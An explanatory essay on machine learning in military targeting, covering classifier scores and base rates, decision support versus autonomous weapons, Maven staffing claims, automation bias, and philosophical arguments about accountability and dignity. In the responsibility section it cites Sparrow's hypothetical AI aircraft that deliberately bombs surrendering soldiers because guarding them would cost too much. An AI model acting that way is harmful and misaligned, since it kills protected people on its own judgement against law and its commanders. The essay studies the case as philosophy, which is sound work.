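# Machine learning as a replacement for human effort, and the need for human judgement in war

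## What do machine learning and human judgement each do in a military decision?

Machine learning fits a program to examples so that it can perform a task without anyone writing the rules by hand. Armed forces use it to search satellite images and phone signals, rank possible targets and guide weapons. Until recently, people did most of this work, and it took many of them to watch video, compare maps and cross-check files. Human effort means the time and attention they spent on it. Human judgement is narrower and means a person weighing facts, uncertainty and values to decide whether an act is justified.

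In practice, routine labour and judgement are hard to separate. An analyst who watches a building for forty minutes is doing routine work, but she may also learn that headquarters is wrong about what the building is. Armed forces buy machine learning mostly to save labour, but military law and ethics require human judgement.

Public argument about military AI has tended to dwell on weapons that fire by themselves. Much of the technology does its work earlier. AI-based decision support is now a fixture of armed conflict, concentrated in planning, targeting and evaluating attacks, according to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026). (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that states mandate to protect people in war.)

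### One target, from image to assessment

The targeting process runs from finding a possible target to identifying it, approving the attack, striking and assessing the result. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff describe two kinds of targeting in *JP 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition of American targeting doctrine. Deliberate targeting deals with known targets on a schedule, while dynamic targeting deals mainly with targets that turn up during operations. Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In an invented example, an armed group may be storing rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town, and a family lives next door.

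In the *find* step, a drone photographs the town. Analysts used to go through the frames until someone noticed lorries backing up to the warehouse at night. A trained model can scan every frame from every district and mark buildings whose traffic resembles that of known depots. At this point the warehouse is only an "emerging target", a detection that merits a closer look. It may still end up on the no-strike list of places that forces must not attack.

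*Fix.* Staff point more sensors at the warehouse to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. An analyst would compare the video with phone intercepts and older photographs and notice any inconsistencies. Software can now merge such sources and report a match.

In the tracking step, someone watches the target until the strike is over, and goes back to fixing its position if they lose it. The work is dull, but it is how a person learns, for example, that lorries leave a site empty or that children cut across its yard at four o'clock. A model can follow vehicles from frame to frame and count the people who come and go.

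In the *target* step, staff check the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire). They choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and an authorised officer approves or refuses the attack. Software has been part of this step for some time. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in some states it estimates incidental civilian casualties, and commanders use the figure as one source among others. Newer tools have a broader role. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI-enabled tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, and its chief AI officer spoke of a network of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated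 Bloomberg report.

In the *engage* step, a crew receives the order and fires. They are supposed to keep checking the scene for changes. Crews once steered the missile by hand, but a model on board can now recognise the building and steer towards it.

In the assessment stage, analysts confirm the hit, estimate the damage and may recommend a second strike. A model can compare images from before and after the strike, but it can measure damage to a building more easily than it can establish who was inside.

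The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the find, fix, track and assess steps as heavy on intelligence and surveillance, and the target and engage steps as heavy on labour and decision-making. If machines did the surveillance and people made the decisions, the machines would still influence those decisions, because the earlier steps determine what is in the file an officer uses to approve a strike. If a person compiled the file, the officer can ask what that person doubted.

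### How people train a model, and what its score means

Developers start with a collection of images, each labelled as showing a depot or not. The program contains a large set of adjustable numbers that turn any image into a score between 0 and 1. A training procedure compares the score with the label, shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the collection many times. The developers don't write rules about features such as lorries or loading doors. After training, they run the program on labelled images they had held back and count its mistakes. A program that sorts cases into categories in this way is called a classifier.

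Suppose the warehouse scores 0.9. If the model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 test images that scored 0.9 showed depots. Many models are not well calibrated, in which case the score only ranks the images. Either way, the score describes a group of images that the program treats alike, and does not mean that anyone saw a rocket.

Even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose a district has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are depots, and the model flags 90 per cent of the depots and 5 per cent of the other buildings. It will flag 90 depots and 495 other buildings, so a flagged building has only about a 15 per cent chance of being a depot. The model still greatly narrows the search, from 10,000 buildings to 585. But someone has to examine those 585 to find the depots, because most of them will be homes and shops.

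Somebody must also choose the threshold, the score above which the software raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more depots but also wrongly flags more bakeries. Developers can also build in deferral, where the system passes a case to a person under a set rule, for instance when the score falls between 0.3 and 0.8. This kind of deferral helps with middling scores but not with scores that are high and wrong.

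Those cases arise because a model produces a score for any image, including images of things absent from its training. If the training examples came from a desert campaign, where depots were lone sheds with night traffic, a wholesale bakery with loading doors and vans at 3 a.m. may score highly as a depot. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly become less useful once fighting starts, because each side keeps changing its behaviour to surprise the other and the old examples no longer represent the new conditions. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* singles out another weakness, which is that opponents may tamper with data.

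The staff need to know more about a target than a model measures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish a target's physical characteristics, such as shape, size and heat, from its functional ones (what it does, how active it is and why it matters). Sensors generally detect physical characteristics. Functional characteristics are often hard to discern, and establishing them takes a careful review of known facts and some reasoning. A depot, for example, is defined by its function, but a classifier identifies it by its appearance, which is usually but not always good evidence.

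### Prediction, value judgement, decision and action

A prediction is an estimate of something unknown, made from data. "The warehouse is probably a depot" is a prediction, and so is the estimate that a strike will kill between two and five people next door. A value judgement is about how much an outcome matters relative to others, such as how much destroying the rockets matters compared with those deaths. A decision is the choice to strike, wait, look again or leave the place alone. The action is firing the weapon.

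Machine learning produces predictions, even when its output looks like advice. Software that ranks a warehouse above a lookout post as a target has combined predictions with weights that somebody set earlier, possibly a developer who will never see the area. Choosing the threshold for flagging a building as a depot also requires a value judgement, because it depends on whether missing a depot or raising a false alarm is the worse mistake. An officer deciding whether to attack may therefore be relying on earlier value judgements without knowing it.

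Besides making the value judgement, the officer has to judge how far to trust the prediction, what might be missing from it and whether there is time to find out.

### Decision support and the degrees of weapon autonomy

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends options, including targets, and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines two arrangements between these, according to who selects the target and who can intervene.

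| System | Who or what selects the target | The warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-support system | A person, from options that software proposes | Software lists the warehouse; an officer approves a strike by an ordinary aircraft |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator | An operator picks the warehouse; the missile finds its own way there |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | A drone picks the warehouse; an operator watches and can abort |
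| Autonomous weapon without supervision | The weapon | A drone searches the district for buildings that fit a profile and strikes this one |

A semi-autonomous weapon can track and identify possible targets, prioritize selected ones and time the shot by itself, provided that an operator selected the target or a "specific target group". The phrase covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The boundary can be unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives a hypothetical example in which a tank formation scatters before the drones sent to attack it arrive, and finds it uncertain whether the drones may hunt the tanks individually.

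Academics more often use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". A person is in the loop when the system cannot attack without that person's consent, and on the loop when the system can attack unprompted but the person supervises it and can stop it. The Just Security article matches these terms roughly to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. The terms describe the person's place in the sequence, but not how much the person knows or how much time they have to act. Treaty debates therefore use a more demanding standard called meaningful human control, which requires that people understand a use of force and be able to direct or stop it.

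The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on how it is used. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. That puts a person in the loop by choice, not because the drone lacks the capability to act alone. Autonomy also doesn't depend on machine learning. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and some autonomous weapons use no AI at all, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in a 2026 explainer. With all autonomous weapons, the user may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

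With decision support, the officer knows which target has been proposed because it is on her screen, but she may have no independent reason to believe that it should be a target. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover software that only proposed the warehouse.

### Three rules of the law of war

Three rules govern the officer's choice. *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains all of them.

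The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. If the building with the night-time lorries were a school and its use remained in doubt, the attacker would have to presume that it was not contributing to the enemy's military action. A probability score does not set the level of doubt at which this presumption applies.

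Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An officer might accept a grave risk to a family living next to a warehouse if it holds forty rockets that an armed group will launch tonight, but the same risk would be very hard to defend if it holds three rusted ones, even though the predicted harm is identical. Diakonia's *The principle of proportionality* calls the rule one of the hardest to apply because it balances two factors with little relevance to each other. More data cannot determine how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies. *Proportionality in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) found that state practice has made the rule customary law in both civil wars and wars between states, so it also applies to states that have not joined the treaty that sets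 it out.

Precautions in attack are duties of care. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. For the warehouse, that could mean using a smaller warhead or striking at an hour when the family is out. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If the children come into the yard after the officer has approved the strike, the officer must reconsider it.

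### The tension

The ICRC observes that promoters of decision support stress that it helps militaries plan and decide faster than their adversaries. The Pentagon approved its newest targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. NDTV reports that the doctrine anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An appendix cautions that automation is "not a replacement for human thinking", and a Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

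None of the three legal rules specifies a number of analysts or minutes, but they presuppose that people do some of the work. Verifying a target, weighing the family against the rockets and noticing the children in the yard all take somebody's time, and the analyst did part of that work in her forty minutes. The software is worth buying for the human work it removes, but a force that uses it to cut the forty minutes to one may lose the work the rules require. The officer may then approve what the screen shows, more readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, over other evidence. The force could also spend the thirty-nine minutes it saves on a closer look at the house next door, and the ICRC accepts that careful use of these tools can reduce harm to civilians.

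## Does replacing human effort also replace judgement?

Since the US Army unveiled an early electronic computer called ENIAC in 1946, people have disagreed about whether computers replace thinking or only the drudgery around it.

### What builders and buyers have wanted

One of ENIAC's creators said its purpose was to "replace, as far as possible, the human brain". The remark comes second-hand from *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (DeWees, Umphres and Tung, 2021), which connects it with the *New York Times* report of the time and doesn't name the speaker. By contrast, the War Department (1946) said in its own announcement that ENIAC did not "replace original human thinking" and freed scientists from long calculations.

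Both descriptions were partly true. Guns were no use without firing tables, which gunners used to aim, and the Army had needed about 200 trained people, called "computers", to complete them. ENIAC could do the arithmetic. But people still had to turn each problem into equations, break the equations into steps and set the machine's switches, according to the War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946). Arithmetic is easy to hand over because a sum is either right or wrong, and a person who works it out by hand learns little beyond the answer.

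The American psychologist Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, thought that much intellectual work was routine preparation. He recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating, and plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. He proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while machines do the routine work in between. People would also deal with very unlikely situations, which he thought were together too likely to neglect.

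He also didn't expect the partnership to last for ever, and conceded that machines might in time outdo the brain at most of its work. He saw a less attractive arrangement already in use, where automation had replaced most of the operators and those who remained were there "more to help than to be helped", doing whatever engineers had failed to automate. An officer who sits at a screen mainly because the rules require a person to press "approve" would be more like one of these operators than a partner.

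Developers who train a program on labelled images, as in the depot example, count it a success when it can replace a human labeller on one question, what the image shows. Her label, "depot", doesn't record that she spent ten minutes thinking the building was a bakery, and she wasn't asked whether to bomb it. If the labels come from elsewhere, such as what troops found when they entered the building, the program may end up better than any analyst at that one question. How much judgement is lost when a program replaces a labeller depends on what else she was doing while she worked out the answer.

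In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) treats replacement as a choice that developers and buyers make between AI that imitates and replaces workers and AI that augments them, making new products and services possible. He argues that augmentation creates far more value in the end, but that technologists, executives and policymakers currently have "excess incentives for automation". He worries that workers whom a machine can replace lose the bargaining power to claim a share of what it produces. He isn't writing about the quality of decisions, but something similar may hold in a military headquarters. An analyst whom everyone needs can delay a strike by saying that she isn't satisfied, which is harder once the strike could go ahead without her.

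The Pentagon set up Project Maven, its programme for applying machine learning to drone video, to deal with a backlog. In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), the deputy secretary, Robert Work, ordered a new team to "augment or automate" the processing of the video, reduce the burden on the people analysing it, and turn data into intelligence "at speed", but he did not ask for fewer analysts. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, regarded adding 1,000 more analysts as neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). Maven cost about $70 million and would not pay for itself through savings on salaries, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

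The team's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, said that people and computers would "work symbiotically", which was Licklider's word. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Even if nobody loses a job, this changes how much attention each building gets. An analyst who covers three hours of video in an hour, instead of one, gives each hour of video twenty minutes. Millions of hours were coming in, and twenty minutes is a gain for the many that nobody would otherwise have opened. But a building that an analyst would previously have watched throughout gets two-thirds less attention.

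Some officers suspected that suppliers wanted more than this. Gross, DeMaio and Ketchum, all serving US colonels, wrote in *Artificial Judgement* (2018) that the defence industry "appears intent to write humans out of the equation". They gave no example, so their claim is better evidence of unease inside the forces than of companies' plans. They recommended pairing people with machines and leaving life-and-death decisions to the people.

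The stated aims are mostly about volume and speed, so they don't amount to a plan to replace judgement. But a force can still lose judgement unintentionally by pursuing more volume or speed.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. This decision-support system gathers data from many sensors, runs image-recognition models over it, and passes strike requests up the chain of command for approval. The corps refined it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco writes that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff and is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history.

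That would be a hundredfold reduction. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. Most of the interviewees had helped to build, fund or use the system. Her paper is about how the Army and its suppliers built the system, and it mentions the staffing comparison only in passing. She cites no source for the comparison and does not define "performance", which could mean targets processed per hour, the time from detection to strike, or the share of strikes that hit the right target.

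The settings also differ, because the Iraq cell worked in a war, whereas Scarlet Dragon is an exercise that starts with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. An exercise can show how fast a request travels, but it is a much weaker test of whether anyone would have noticed a family next door to the target. The headcounts may not be comparable either, because Probasco does not say who is counted in each. At least 21 software and AI companies helped develop Maven, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises.

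The effect on judgement depends mostly on what the other 1,980 people had been doing, which the comparison does not show. If they were mostly moving files between systems that could not exchange data, the Army would lose very little judgement by doing without them, but it would lose more if several hundred of them were reading intercepts and arguing about what the buildings were.

The figure is also two years old. CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a Pentagon push to make Maven a program of record, an established part of its procurement, to support operations across its regional and functional commands. A count from one corps during an exercise is poor evidence of how many people now work on each target.

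Probasco also reports that Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting targets that staff dismiss as well as those they choose. She doesn't say how many people would make these decisions. If it were 20, and they did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. With 2,000 people, it would get two hours. Seventy-two seconds might be enough for many cases, such as a tank firing from open desert, but a warehouse on the edge of a town would probably need longer.

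### Why judgement depends on some of the work

Software can replace some human effort without any loss. According to Probasco, staff without Maven work through the firing process by hand, with many inefficiencies and chances for error. Software that copies coordinates from one form to another removes both the labour and the mistakes. A rough test is whether doing the task could change the worker's mind about the target. Watching the yard at four o'clock could do so, but copying coordinates could not unless they were obviously wrong, such as a point in the sea.

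In Licklider's own example, clerical work and judgement are harder to separate than he suggested. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. He spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, then found the answer in a few seconds. He counted the hours as clerical work. Yet no two of the experimenters had defined their measure of noise in the same way, which a reader of the finished graph would want to know and might never suspect. A machine that returned the graph at once would have saved him those hours, but he might not have learned that the measures differed.

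The same thing happens with intelligence. Suppose the file on the warehouse says, "Intercept confirms weapons at the site." In the transcript, a man says that the stuff is in the big shed, but the town has two big sheds. The person or machine that wrote the summary made a reasonable inference, and an officer who reads only the summary has no reason to question it. A reviewer has to read some of the raw material because the summary leaves out the details that would give her good reason to doubt it.

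An officer who has thirty minutes to review a target can open the video, ask how old the latest image is and telephone somebody who knows the town. If she has twenty seconds, she can read only the address, the score and the casualty estimate. She can still refuse, but she would need a reason, and most possible reasons are in material she hasn't opened. Automation bias, which experimenters have studied at length, makes this worse, but even an officer who distrusts the software completely cannot check a target in twenty seconds, and if she refuses everything, her commander will replace her.

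More time would not be enough if the officer sees only what the software has selected. The model flagged 585 of the district's 10,000 buildings. The officer could spend a whole day on one flagged warehouse without learning how many ordinary buildings have lorries outside at night. An analyst who had watched the district for a month would know, and would give the lorries less weight as evidence. Software can also filter the information within a file. It may report that three sources agree when all three trace back to the same informant, and the officer would have to see the original reports to discover this.

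Human analysts also filter information, and they miss things when they are tired or bored. But thirty analysts have different blind spots, and they argue with each other. A single model makes the same mistake in every district where the same conditions arise, and a reviewer who sees only its output may take the repetition for confirmation.

Loss of skill is slower and easier to overlook. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial processes. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave the operator to do the rest and monitor the machine. The operator gets less practice, but must still take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest. Licklider had left improbable situations to people because he assumed they would handle them well. Bainbridge argued that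 people keep that ability only if they also do the ordinary work.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extends this worry to ethics and calls it moral deskilling. She argues that people become good at moral decisions through repeated practice in real situations, so technology that takes away the practice can erode the ability. If this applies to targeting, an officer who has always been given a casualty estimate and a recommended weapon might never learn to notice when an attack is lawful on paper but still a bad idea. Vallor presents deskilling as a risk, and accepts that technology could strengthen moral skills instead. Losing a skill is a problem only if the organisation still relies on someone having it. Longhand calculation, for example, has largely disappeared without being missed.

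Probasco's paper contains a small piece of evidence on this. Soldiers using Maven noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. They could do this because they could tell a good detection from a bad one. Probasco doesn't discuss where they learned that skill, but experience of examining images themselves would surely help, and soldiers who have only seen images highlighted by an algorithm may lack that experience. If so, trials with today's operators will make human review look more reliable than it will be in ten years.

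### Pressure on the last slow step

Speeding up one part of a process draws attention to the parts that remain slow. Suppose that finding a target takes 60 minutes and reviewing it takes 30, so review is a third of the total. Software then cuts the finding to 1 minute and leaves the review alone. The total falls from 90 minutes to 31, and review now makes up 97 per cent of it. In general, if finding takes *F* minutes and review takes *R*, the share of time that goes on review is

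*R* / (*F* + *R*),

which approaches 100 per cent as *F* shrinks. The reviewers are doing exactly what they did before, but on a chart of where the time goes they have become the entire problem.

The time a commander would save by shortening each step has also changed. Halving the search would once have saved 30 minutes per target, but would now save only 30 seconds. Halving the review would now save 15 of the total 31 minutes. The search is sixty times as fast as it was, but the whole process is only about three times as fast, and better target-finding software can't push it past three times while review still takes half an hour. Someone who has paid for a sixtyfold improvement is likely to ask why the whole process hasn't sped up more.

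ENIAC's time was divided in much the same way. According to the War Department, its first problem would have taken human computers 100 man-years, and the machine's operators completed it in two weeks. Two hours of that were electronic computing, and the rest went on reviewing the results and on details of operation. The historian Thomas Haigh told Communications of the ACM that the machine finished its work "in a flash" and spent most of its time waiting for people. Two weeks was still very fast for a calculation that had been out of reach, and skimping on the checks would have gained little. Waiting matters more for a targeting cell, because a rocket crew may drive off while the officer reads. The delay is a real military disadvantage and sometimes endangers the civilians at whom the rockets are aimed.

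The volume of targets adds to the pressure to shorten reviews. A cell that reviews 1,000 targets a day for 30 minutes each needs 500 person-hours, or about 63 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, it needs under 6 person-hours, which one reviewer could manage in a shift. A headquarters that is short of lawyers and experienced officers will find it far easier to shorten the reviews than to recruit another 62 people. Even if nobody decides to shorten them, reviews get shorter when the queue grows every day and the staff does not.

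How commanders measure success also affects this. Probasco writes that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the Maven work at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. She praises this, with some reason, because it gave the developers a practical goal instead of a list of software milestones. But a measure of efficiency captures the time a review took much more readily than the strike on a bakery that the review prevented. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour does at least include decisions to dismiss a target.

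Formal approval can remain in place through all of this. The officer still presses the button, and the organisation chart is the same as before the software arrived. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Spending the saved time on harder cases

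One could reply that nobody has to cut human review. Software that finds targets in a minute frees a great deal of human time, which a force could spend on the cases that most need thought. The War Department expected something similar in 1946, when it said that the mathematician was needed "more than ever" to set up problems for the ENIAC computer.

The arithmetic supports the reply. Before automation, a force that spent 60 minutes finding each target and 30 minutes reviewing it needed 1,500 person-hours a day to handle 1,000 targets. After automation, it has several options.

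| What the force does | Targets a day | Review of each target | Person-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as before, without the software | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 1,500 |
| Keeps its staff and reviews for longer | 1,000 | 89 minutes | 1,500 |
| Keeps its staff and handles more targets | About 2,900 | 30 minutes | 1,500 |
| Keeps the review and cuts its staff | 1,000 | 30 minutes | About 517 |
| Cuts the review as well | 1,000 | 20 seconds | About 22 |

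Every row but the first uses the same software. With the longer reviews, the force could also divide the time unevenly. If 900 of the targets were straightforward and got their usual half-hour, the other 100 could have more than ten hours each. No targeting cell has ever had that much time for routine work, and having it would very probably save lives. So replacing human effort does not have to replace judgement, and could in principle allow a good deal more of it.

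Whether replacing human effort also replaces judgement depends on what the force decides about people and numbers. It has to keep the staff. If the business case for the software already counted the 983 hours of finding as a saving, the force has no hours left to reassign. Someone who has spent years watching drone video may also be excellent at identifying buildings but have no training in weighing civilian deaths against a military advantage, so the force must either train her for that or assign her questions she can already answer.

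The force also has to limit the number of targets to what its people can review, and hold the software's other candidates until someone can review them. Otherwise it will drift from the second row of the table to the third and beyond, because lowering the model's threshold can always produce more candidates.

Somebody must decide which cases are hard enough to need a long review. The model's score is a poor guide, since it can be high when the model is wrong. Facts about the situation are better signs, such as people living next door to the target, information that traces back to a single source, or images that are a week old. A random sample of the apparently easy cases should also get the long review, or nobody will find out which hard cases were overlooked. Reviewers need the raw material and enough regular practice to read it well. They also need the authority to send a target back because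 they are unconvinced, without having to prove that the software is wrong.

If targets that nobody has had time to review stay off the strike list, some warehouses full of rockets will be left standing. A commander under fire will notice the effect at once, but may never learn that an unreviewed strike hit a bakery by mistake.

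## Why should a person judge the use of force?

An analyst who realises that a suspected depot is a bakery prevents a mistake. If software came to make such mistakes less often than she does, there would need to be another reason to keep her in the role. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several reasons for keeping a person in charge of killing, some of which don't depend on who is more accurate. Most of them were writing about autonomous weapons, but some of their arguments apply equally to an officer approving targets on a screen.

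### Who answers for a wrongful death

When a machine does harm, people normally blame its maker or user. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines make this unfair, because a person deserves blame for what a machine does only if they could have predicted it, and nobody can predict, even in principle, what a learning machine will do. So for some harms, nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias thought it unrealistic to avoid this outcome by giving up such machines. The problem remains even if the machine stops learning before anyone uses it. Developers who freeze a model after training still can't predict how it will score every building in a town they have never seen.

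In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) turned the gap into an objection to autonomous weapons by arguing that a side fights justly only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths it causes. In his view, killing people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin". Relatives of the dead are owed an explanation of who was responsible and why, and courts cannot prosecute a war crime without a defendant.

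He imagined an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs enemy soldiers after they have laid down their weapons. By his stipulation this is no malfunction. The machine has a full picture of the situation and has calculated, perhaps, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow then looked for somebody to put on trial:

- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong people. They also built it to make choices that they could not foresee, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
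- The commander ordered the mission but did not control the choice of target, so punishing her would be unfair.
- The machine cannot suffer, and Sparrow took punishment to require suffering. If engineers did build a machine whose suffering mattered, it would in effect be a soldier, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be blamed themselves. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim about punishment, but most replies have focused on the commander.

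Armed forces prefer to say that commanders are responsible for the weapons they deploy. An artillery officer knows that some shells will land off target, and she accepts responsibility for them when she orders them fired. Sparrow agreed that the same reasoning applied to the weapons of his day, whose autonomy amounted to occasional unreliability. He rejected it only for machines that choose their own targets in a stronger sense, which he admitted was hard to define.

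A classifier that mistakes a bakery for a depot isn't acting for reasons of its own, so the comparison to artillery fits it fairly well. Using an unpredictable weapon can also be grounds for blame. If an officer knows that developers trained a weapon on isolated desert sheds and that nobody has tested it in towns, but sends it into a town anyway, she can't excuse herself by saying she had no idea what it would do.

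The law makes this reply harder to put into practice. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, examined the problem in a 2013 report. Commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known that he was planning it and failed to prevent or punish it. A weapon doesn't plan crimes, and Heyns doubted that commanders would understand its programming well enough to justify convicting them. So many people help to build such a system that perhaps none of them understands how all its parts interact. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but usually from another country and without much money. Heyns suggested that armed forces might name a responsible person before each use, record what the weapon does and review every lethal attack.

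In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would give victims' relatives somebody to hold to account. A general who accepted it would still not be guilty of an error she could not have prevented, but she would have less cause to complain of unfairness than if the blame had been imposed on her.

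The hardest remaining case is one in which the developers tested the weapon properly, the officer used it in suitable conditions, and it still killed the family next door. When artillery does this, people call it an accident. Sparrow allowed for accidents and objected only to weapons with which it is *typically* impossible to find a responsible person. His objection is therefore stronger against a weapon that often fails inexplicably than against one that rarely does.

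### Being killed without anyone considering it

Suppose the weapon makes no mistake. The men in the warehouse are fighters, the law permits an attack, and nobody else is hurt. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, held that leaving the decision to a machine would still be wrong. In his view, a killing is legitimate only if a person has made an informed and considered decision about it, and this applies to every use of force. An automated process can sort people into categories but cannot consider whether someone should die, so its killings are arbitrary even when it sorts correctly.

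Asaro supported the first premise by comparing war with a court. A defendant has a right to question whether a rule fits his case, and to get an answer from people who can understand the question. A program would not satisfy that right even if its verdicts matched those of good judges. He therefore distinguished the empirical question of whether a machine could decide acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to decide at all.

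Heyns raised the same question in the United Nations report. Even if autonomous weapons saved lives on average, he wrote, it might be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, and if so, no other consideration could justify using them. This argument rests on the belief that a human being somewhere should feel the loss of each life. It covers enemy fighters as well as civilians, unlike most of the law on targeting. Heyns added that people sometimes show more mercy than the law demands, but a machine built to meet the legal minimum would not.

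Opponents point out that armies already kill without considering anyone in particular. A gunner doesn't know who is standing where the shell lands, and a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. Sparrow argued in *Robots and Respect* that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones because they fail to show respect for enemy combatants. Jenkins and Purves, in a 2016 reply also called *Robots and Respect*, called the distinction "illusory". Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a soldier is killed by a machine or by another soldier.

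Landmines are the weaker of the two examples, because a person can consistently object to both landmines and autonomous weapons. Asaro counted landmines among the precursors of autonomous weapons, and Heyns gave the absence of a human decision as one reason for banning landmines.

Artillery is a more serious problem for the dignity argument. The argument's defenders can say that an officer considered the attack, including the place, the hour and who was likely to be there, even though she considered no individual. But if that is enough, it may also be enough when she sends an autonomous weapon against one particular warehouse. Dignity would then rule out only weapons that range so widely that nobody has thought about the people they will encounter. If someone must instead consider each person separately, the argument also rules out much ordinary shelling and bombing. Asaro's wording, a considered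 decision "in each and every use of force", fits the weaker requirement that someone consider each attack.

If an officer who thinks carefully is twice as likely as the machine to hit the house next to the target, the family living there might reasonably prefer the machine. Asaro argued that nobody has to choose between them, because a machine that was better than any person at telling civilians from fighters could advise the officer and leave the decision to her. This would work only where there is time for advice, and Sparrow expected that some kinds of fighting, especially in the air, would soon be too fast for it.

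### Acting for moral reasons

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offered two further objections in 2015. They wanted objections that would hold however good the technology became. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out the first of them in three steps:

1. A machine could exercise moral judgement only if someone could reduce moral judgement to a complete set of rules.
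2. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to a complete set of rules.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second step relied on other philosophers. John McDowell had argued that however subtle a moral code is, cases will eventually turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy held that moral judgement responds to the particulars of each case rather than to general principles. An officer might have a rule that permits a strike when only armed guards are present, and then see that one of the guards is about twelve and is holding the rifle for somebody else. She could add an exception, but other cases would arise in which the revised rule seemed wrong.

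The first step is the weaker one. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that a machine could use machine learning to infer its own moral principles from sample cases. This objection was fair in 2015 and is stronger now that almost all the systems under discussion use machine learning.

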